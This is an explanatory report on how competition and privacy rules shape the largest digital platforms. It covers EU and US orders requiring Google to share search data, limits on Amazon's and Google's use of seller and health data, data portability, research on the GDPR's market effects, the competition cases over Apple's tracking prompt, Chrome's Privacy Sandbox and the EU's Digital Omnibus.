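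### What rivals will get from January 2027

The July decision also replaces most of the other terms of Google's first offer.

| | Google's first programme | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Location | Country | Region |
| Behaviour | Clicks | Clicks and other interactions, with times given as ranges |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years for each recipient |
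| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they offer search |
| Price | Google wanted to charge what the data was worth | Google's extra costs plus a limited return |

According to Rijo, rivals will receive daily records. Google must generally share the data it uses to improve its own search engine, except what the privacy rules remove. It doesn't have to share its algorithms.

To qualify, a search engine must have had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU on average over the past year. It must also have operated there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised over €50 million. Google can refuse companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by a country that poses serious security or data protection risks. The Wolters Kluwer commentary objects that Google should not be the one to judge security risks, and that technically excellent newcomers with little capital will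 get no data.

The pricing formula may also favour larger recipients. Google can charge for preparing, storing and sending the data but normally not for its value, and recipients split the common running costs equally. If those costs are €10 million a year and five companies take the data, each pays €2 million. That is €20 per user for an engine with 100,000 users and 4 cents per user for one with 50 million. Google may add a further margin for very large recipients, which could include OpenAI, but that would not lower the small engine's bill.

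The Wolters Kluwer commentary points out that a low price also gives Google a reason to delay, because it will earn almost nothing from sharing and may lose users to the recipients. Google has to finalise its price offer by January 2027 and give a rival access within 10 days of signing a licence and agreeing the price. The rival gets no temporary access while they dispute the price.

The decision carries no fine because it is meant to specify how Google must comply (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September 2026 and asked it to suspend the search-data order, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the suspension request by early December.

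### How much the data could help

Allcott and colleagues estimate that sharing Google's click data with Bing would raise Bing's market share only slightly. The data would improve the quality of small search engines more, but they, like Bing, would have to persuade people to try them.

The AI chatbot ChatGPT, by contrast, already has a vast audience, and Google's records would show OpenAI which pages people chose when they looked up recent or obscure facts. If sharing this data weakens Google, the main beneficiary may therefore be another very large company. Searchers would still gain a strong second choice, but the small European search engines that the DMA's supporters often mention might not benefit.

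Sceptics also worry that rivals will use Google's data instead of building anything themselves. The Commission forbids recipients to copy Google's results systematically, and the seven-day delay and five-year limit give them a reason to develop their own technology. But learning from clicks can be hard to distinguish from copying results. In 2011 Google planted false results for about 100 nonsense searches, and a few of them soon appeared on Bing. Microsoft replied that it had used clicks from people who had agreed to share them, as one signal among many. For a common search, a rival can weigh thousands of clicks against its own evidence. But when only one person has made a search, the record shows little more than how Google ranked the pages and which one that person chose, so an engine that learns from it will partly reproduce Google's ranking.

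### The American remedy

After ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly, Judge Mehta ordered the company in September 2025 to share certain data with "qualified competitors" that the court approves, as PYMNTS's *Google Appeals Landmark US Antitrust Ruling Over Search Monopoly* (2026) reports. He decided not to break the company up. The order covers a single copy of parts of Google's search index (its catalogue of web pages) and some of the records of user behaviour that Google uses to rank results, but not advertising data. To qualify, a company must meet security standards and show that it plans to compete in search.

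Mehta also went further than the EU in one respect. According to Mediaweek, he allowed some competitors to show Google's results as their own for a limited period, to give them time to develop their own technology. A newcomer could then offer good results on its first day, whereas European recipients will get raw data that they have to learn from. But the newcomer would depend on Google for the core of its product.

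But good results may not be enough to win users. Startpage, a Dutch search engine, has shown Google's results under contract for many years and promises not to track its users, yet it remains tiny. Mehta's limits on Google's default contracts may therefore matter more than data sharing, because they affect which search engine people try.

When it appealed, Google also asked to delay the data sharing. According to PC Gamer, Google argued that competitors would see trade secrets it could never recover, even if it won. Delay could also do permanent harm to rivals, since a small company may not survive until the appeals end. Cliqz closed four years before Article 6(11) took effect.

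The US government has also appealed. In July it asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the part of the remedy that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google replied in October that competing on the merits can never break antitrust law. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026. Google has also told the trial court that the government wants measures beyond those Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

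### Keeping sellers' data away from Amazon's shop

Shops that sell through Amazon need protection from Amazon using their data to imitate their successful products more than they need a copy of Amazon's data.

In 2020 the Commission accused Amazon of feeding independent sellers' private business data, such as orders, revenues and visits to their offers, into the systems that guided its own retail decisions. In December 2022 Amazon promised that for five years it would not use such data to compete with sellers. The promise covers employees and automated tools, and an independent trustee monitors compliance. The Commission closed the case without a fine and without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law.

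Amazon had an internal rule against using individual sellers' data. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had got around it, for example by studying sales of another company's car-boot organiser before Amazon launched its own. A ban on using such data therefore achieves little unless someone checks who looks at it.

Article 6(2) of the DMA turned Amazon's temporary promise into a standing rule that no gatekeeper may use its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. The rule has no exception for consent, unlike Article 5(2), which lets users agree to the combining of their personal data.

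Gatekeepers do much of the checking themselves. They restrict access to the data, train employees and audit their own data flows, then report to the European Commission. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) describes a gatekeeper whose lawyers inspect a random sample of data requests every week. If the lawyers inspect 50 of 1,000 requests and one of the 1,000 is improper, they have a 5% chance of seeing it, and they may not recognise it as improper if the employee gave a plausible reason. Sampling can detect widespread misuse, but it will usually miss a single improper request, even if that request gives an employee enough data to copy a successful product.

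The Commission says it has evidence that its scrutiny has stopped gatekeepers from doing some harmful things, but it publishes no figures on whether sellers have benefited. Researchers could test this by comparing how often Amazon enters its sellers' most successful product lines in Europe, where the ban applies, and in the United States.

Even perfect compliance with data separation would leave Amazon with a lot of information. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) tracked more than 160,000 products from independent sellers on Amazon's American site. Within ten months, Amazon had begun selling 3% of them itself, and it tended to choose popular, well-reviewed ones. The study found this pattern using public information on the site, so Amazon could identify many of the same products without private data. Separation probably protects sellers best when the valuable information is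 invisible to outsiders, such as how many people looked at a product without buying it.

### Keeping health data out of advertising

Separating data can also stop a company from gaining an advantage when it buys another. Google agreed in 2019 to buy Fitbit, which makes wristbands that record heart rate, sleep and exercise. The Commission feared that these records would strengthen Google's already powerful position in online advertising. It approved the purchase in December 2020 after Google promised that for ten years it would not use European users' Fitbit health data for ads. Google must store this data separately from the data it uses for advertising, and a trustee monitors compliance. The Commission can extend the advertising ban by up to ten more years.

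Australia's competition authority refused a similar promise that month because it doubted that anyone could monitor such a long commitment in such a complex industry. Google has since told Fitbit users to move to Google accounts, which has made the barrier harder to see from outside. No breach of the advertising promise seems to have come to light, but outsiders could hardly detect one, because they would have to show that Google chose an ad using someone's heart rate rather than, say, a search for running shoes.

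The Fitbit barrier protects users even if they never change their settings. The DMA's consent rule separates data only when users refuse to let it be combined. The Commission reports that more than 45% of users refuse for some gatekeepers, and that the figure reaches 90% for some requests. Neither kind of separation gives rivals data to build with, but both can slow the growth of the platform's lead.

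### Letting users take their data elsewhere

Users could also give rivals data themselves. Since 2018, the GDPR has let people take a copy of their data from one service to another, a right known as data portability. Article 6(9) of the DMA makes this right more useful by requiring gatekeepers to offer continuous, real-time access free of charge. If Dana lived in the EU, she could let a new shopping app automatically receive records of her Amazon purchases. Because she would choose which records to share, portability avoids Google's objection about searches that people never agreed to pass on.

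Few people have used the gatekeepers' tools for downloading data. The Commission reports that thousands of people have done so and that about 40 outside companies have connected to the tools. The gatekeepers' services have hundreds of millions of users in the EU.

One reason is that people often have nowhere useful to take their data. *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021), by Emmanuel Syrmoudis and colleagues, examined 182 online services. The most popular services let people export more data than smaller ones did and offered more ways to import it. A user could get a file from a large platform and find that a small competitor had no way to upload it. Building an import tool costs money, which a small company may not recover if few customers use it.

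How much a user gains from moving her data also depends on the kind of data. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning about one user from learning from everybody. A music app can use Dana's listening history to recommend songs to her at once, so she gains from moving it. But her search history would hardly improve a new search engine, which needs the clicks of many people. She would be making the effort and sharing private information mainly for the benefit of others. Moving her posts from Facebook also helps her little, because her friends don't move with them.

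Portability looks more promising when it removes a practical obstacle to switching. In December 2025, Apple and Google released a test version of a tool that moves messages, photos, passwords and app data between iPhones and Android phones. People who want a new phone already have a reason to use it. They may have a similar reason to move data to an AI assistant, which becomes more useful as soon as it has their plans and preferences. Fabric, a company that already uses the gatekeepers' tools, lets people collect their data from several platforms and pass selected parts to other apps and AI agents.

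## Whether privacy rules strengthen the largest platforms

Making a platform share its data conflicts with a central aim of privacy law, which is to keep personal data from spreading. A privacy rule that stops data from moving between companies may also weaken competition by leaving the largest platforms further ahead, because they collect so much data themselves.

### How equal rules can have unequal effects

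Suppose a platform uses 1,000 records about shoppers, 700 from its own services and 300 from other companies. A small advertising company uses 100 records, 10 of its own and 90 from others. A law that halves the flow of data between companies leaves the platform with 850 records and the small company with 55. The platform had 10 times as many records as the small company before the law, and has more than 15 times as many after it.

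Losing off-platform data still hurts the platform, since Wernerfelt and colleagues found that Meta's ads work less well without it. The loss strengthens the platform's position against competitors only if its advertisers find the alternatives even worse.

Large companies may also get consent more easily, as the economists James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker argued in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2015). Someone who reads ten specialist websites answers ten consent requests, while someone who finds similar articles on one big site answers one. Websites may also favour well-known suppliers, because a supplier that mishandles visitors' data can get the website into legal trouble. And the fixed costs of compliance take a larger share of a small company's revenue.

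### What websites did when the GDPR took effect

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied 27,303 popular websites around 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. Their software visited each site from a French internet address and recorded which technology vendors the site contacted for services such as ads, visitor statistics and video. The team scanned the sites once just before 25 May and 13 times afterwards, until December.

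Within a week, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4. The team measured concentration with an index that sums the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares. A market split equally among ten companies would score 1,000, and a monopoly would score 10,000.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after a week | Vendors per site after 27 weeks | Concentration after a week | Concentration after 27 weeks |
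|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | –14% | No change | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | –24% | –6% | +25% | +6% |
| Visitor statistics | –11% | –2% | +6% | No change |
| Social media | –12% | –3% | +4% | –4% |

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration in the first week. Without them, concentration among the remaining vendors would have fallen by 6%. Sites that had used Google's advertising platform alongside a competitor's and dropped one of them kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

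Consent requests do not seem to have caused the rise in concentration. Concentration rose by about 20% at sites with tools for displaying privacy notices or consent requests and 17% at sites without them, which suggests that websites' choices mattered more than their visitors'. However, the study's software never answered a consent request, so the study provides little evidence about what happened after visitors answered one.

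The overall index rose only from 146 to 171, equivalent to going from about 68 equal-sized companies to 58. These low values make the market look more competitive than it was, because most sites use several vendors. Google's advertising platform was on 78% of the sites but had a market share of 14.5% by this measure. Johnson and colleagues had no comparable group of websites unaffected by the GDPR, so they place more trust in the sudden drop in vendor use than in the later recovery. Vendor use had been growing before the GDPR and might have grown further without it.

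A second study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* by Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, found the same pattern. It followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, using data collected from the United States. Websites cut their connections to vendors even when they served audiences outside the EU. According to the published version, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and visitor statistics.

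### Apps and start-ups

Privacy law could also help the largest platforms by discouraging newcomers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus from apps by about a third.

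Nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed, so when fewer are launched, users lose some hits along with the unpopular apps they would hardly miss. If one in 1,000 becomes a hit, and the number of new apps falls from 100,000 to 50,000, users lose 50 hits.

The estimate depends on how many of the losses the GDPR caused. In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns objected that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps left because of the law. Google was also removing low-quality apps from its store in those years. The estimate also leaves out any privacy gains, although the NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive.

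In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere. After May 2018, European start-ups closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to start-ups elsewhere. The gap was widest for companies that were new, depended on data or sold to consumers.

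The size of the fall in funding is uncertain. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* gives figures from an early version of the study that imply a drop of about 15% in total funding, while AdExchanger's *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR* gives 36% for the published version. Comparing regions can also exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves $10 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two cities widens by $20 million, twice what Berlin lost. Some investment may have shifted this way, since Jia, Jin and colleagues found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR.

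The data in both studies end in 2019. They show that European start-ups had a harder time at first, but not how many would have grown into competitors of Google or Meta.

### Whether weak enforcement explains the pattern

Many privacy campaigners blame the authorities rather than the law. Under the GDPR, a company cannot freely use even data it collected itself for a new purpose. If authorities had enforced this rule against Google and Meta from the start, the platforms would have lost some of their advantage too.

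Enforcement was weak. According to Johnson and colleagues, regulators imposed no fines over websites' use of cookies until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a survey, 21 of 30 data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Many websites loaded trackers before visitors had answered the consent request. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in how widely apps in Google's UK store used third-party trackers.

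The recovery in vendor numbers fits this explanation, because websites may have brought vendors back once they saw that nobody was being fined. The first week fits less well, because concentration rose most then, when websites had most reason to fear penalties. The increase also lasted longest in advertising, which regulators had criticised most.

Website traffic followed a similar pattern. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) analysed 6,387 websites and estimated that the law reduced weekly visits by 5% after three months and 10% after 18 months. The smallest sites lost the most traffic, and the effect grew with enforcement.

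Stricter enforcement could therefore make concentration worse if it mainly stops small companies from sharing data. It would reduce the platforms' lead only if it also limited what they do with data from their own services. Authorities took until 2023 to reject Meta's main legal arguments for personalised ads. Nobody has been able to study the effects of enforcing the GDPR equally on small companies and large platforms. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, concludes that sites now use fewer trackers but that the structure of the tracking business is largely unchanged, and that fewer, larger companies may dominate it.

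### Apple's tracking prompt

Platforms also make their own privacy rules. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission, through a prompt it designed, before linking what people do in the app with data from other companies' apps and sites. If a user taps "Ask App Not to Track", the phone withholds its advertising identifier, and Apple's rules forbid the app to recognise the user by other means. Apple doesn't count a company's use of data from its own services as tracking, so Apple can use what people do in its App Store to choose the ads it sells there without showing this prompt.

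Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024), Guy Aridor and colleagues found that Meta's ads became much less effective at finding buyers after the changes. Online shops that had depended heavily on Meta lost over a third of their revenue compared with shops that had depended on it less, and small shops were hit hardest.

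App developers coped better. Cristobal Cheyre and colleagues found in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem* (2023) that they adapted to Apple's rule instead of leaving its App Store. This casts some doubt on the idea that the GDPR alone drove out a third of Android apps, although Apple's rule was narrower and developers could still earn money in other ways.

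Users gained some protection. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found that Apple's system did block access to the advertising identifier. But the apps contained about as many tracking components as before, and a few used another method to recognise the same phone across apps. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), Bo Bian and colleagues found that after the prompt arrived, complaints of financial fraud fell more in American neighbourhoods with more iPhone users, by about 3% for a 10% higher share of users. This suggests that criminals had been using some of the data that used to leave people's phones.

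### The competition cases against Apple

European competition authorities accepted that Apple may protect its users' privacy, but objected that Apple made other companies' apps ask for consent in ways its own apps did not have to.

France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its tracking prompt. The prompt didn't meet the GDPR's requirements for consent, so publishers had to show a second request, and users who could refuse tracking once had to agree to it twice. If 60% of users agree to each request, and their answers are independent, only 36% agree to both. The French authority found that this hurt small publishers most, since they depend on data from other companies. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 over the same double request, and Apple said it would appeal. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have overturned either fine.

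Only the German case changes Apple's app-tracking prompt. The Bundeskartellamt opened it in June 2022 and closed it in August 2026 by making Apple's commitments binding. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the authority found Apple's own apps had more favourable consent prompts than other companies' apps. Apple has four months from being served with the decision to make the changes, so they are due around mid-December, and it must keep the commitments for seven years. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts*, writes that the new prompt will also appear in other European countries and that Apple still considers its old rules lawful.

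According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple will remove the word "tracking" and a warning-hand symbol from the prompt. Publishers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why personalised ads pay for their apps, and three ways to avoid asking the same person twice.

Reuter (2026), in the commentary *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, complains that the decision will again make users who don't want tracking get through manipulative clutter. The Bundeskartellamt's president had said the day before that Apple may still protect users beyond the legal minimum, according to iClarified's *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (2026). Removing a second request for the same consent seems hard to object to. The longer text is riskier, because 4,000 characters fill several phone screens,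 and experiments with consent pop-ups have shown how much a small design change can raise the number of people who agree. Comparing refusal rates under the old and new prompts would show the combined effect of the changes, though a high refusal rate under the old prompt may partly reflect Apple's warning hand.

The German advertising association ZAW (2026), which helped bring the complaint, says companies now have a substantial basis for claiming damages from Apple. They would probably still have to prove that Apple broke the law and how much they lost, because the case ended with promises instead of a fine.

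### Google's plan to remove cookies from Chrome

Google announced in January 2020 that it would stop supporting third-party cookies in Chrome within two years. These cookies are set by companies other than the site a person is visiting, and many advertising companies use them to track people across sites. Google proposed to replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. With one of these tools, the browser would work out a person's interests and share only broad topics, such as "hiking", with advertisers.

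The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, feared that rivals would lose their main source of data while Google kept its data on what people did on Search and YouTube. In February 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Google to develop the tools under the CMA's supervision, not to design them to favour its own advertising business, and to limit its use of personal data. Google also had to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, to give the CMA time to intervene.

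Google switched off third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users in January 2024 so that companies could test the tools meant to replace them. In Google's own test, websites that sold ads through Google Ad Manager earned 34% less without cookies, or 20% less if they used the new tools. In an independent field experiment, *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (2025), Zhengrong Gu, Garrett Johnson and Shunto Kobayashi found that websites lost 29% of their ad revenue without cookies and that the new tools recovered only about 4% of the loss. One reason for the small recovery may be that few advertising companies had adopted the tools, which Google might never make compulsory.

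In July 2024 Google said it would keep the cookies and ask users whether to allow them, but in April 2025 it dropped the planned prompt. The CMA released Google from its commitments that October, and Google retired most of the tools. Rivals kept their data, and Chrome users who never change their settings were still tracked. The CMA had prevented Google from gaining an unfair advantage, but it had no power to make Google protect people's privacy.

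### Protecting privacy and competition together

The CMA had tried to avoid this outcome by working with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority. In a joint statement in May 2021, they rejected the rule of thumb that data may move freely within a large group of companies but not between separate ones. Privacy depends on what happens to the data and what people expect. Someone who looks up an illness on one of a company's services may be just as unhappy if the search affects the ads she sees on another as if a stranger had bought the information.

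Duties that bind only the largest companies, such as the Digital Markets Act's rule on combining data, put this idea into practice. Section 19a of Germany's competition act also does so, by giving the Bundeskartellamt extra powers over companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets". Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed in March 2025 that Apple is one of them, as the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Apple* explains.

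Such duties can help, as the example of the platform with 1,000 records shows. After the general privacy law, the platform has 850 records and the small company has 55. If the platform may also use only half of the records from its own services, it has 500, and its lead is about 9 to 1, slightly less than before either rule. Everyone's data is better protected, and the small company's relative position has not worsened. But the small company's ads will work less well than before, and it may have less money to survive on.

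### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, part of which would amend EU law on personal data and cookies. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and rejected two of the main ideas.

In one proposal, the Commission wanted to make clear that information is not personal data for a company that cannot identify the person, even if another company could. An advertising company that sees only a code for each phone might then have fallen outside the GDPR, while a platform whose users log in by name would not. Small companies might have gained from that, but people would have lost protection against companies that can single them out without knowing their names. The EU's data protection authorities raised serious concerns about the Digital Omnibus package, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*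 (2026).

*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) says the same text contains a relative definition. Both descriptions can be right, because the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that, under the existing law, coded data can be personal for one company and not for another.

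The other idea was to let people set their cookie preferences once in their browser and require websites to follow them. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, writes that the Council moved to delete this duty after intensive lobbying. A browser setting would have spared people hundreds of requests and removed the advantage of large sites that need to ask only once. But it could have given Google, which makes Chrome, the kind of control over other companies' consent requests that Apple has on the iPhone. Google still opposed the duty, perhaps because it also earns money from ads on those companies' websites.

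Under the Council's text, websites could use cookies without consent for six purposes, including counting visitors and measuring ads chosen only to match the page. That should help small publishers, who could, without building profiles, show advertisers that contextual ads work. If a visitor refused consent, the site would have to wait four months before asking again, instead of the six the Commission proposed. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, argues that even the Commission's original cookie reforms did not go far enough and that the same authorities would read any new exemptions narrowly.

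The Council did accept a third idea, that companies may rely on legitimate interest instead of consent to develop and run AI systems with personal data. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many companies already claim this, but their legal position was disputed. The change would reduce legal uncertainty somewhat for a start-up. It would probably help a company such as Meta more, because Meta already holds years of posts and photos that a start-up cannot obtain.

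None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and cookies, according to noyb's *Ranking*. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the political groups were still far apart in October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council.
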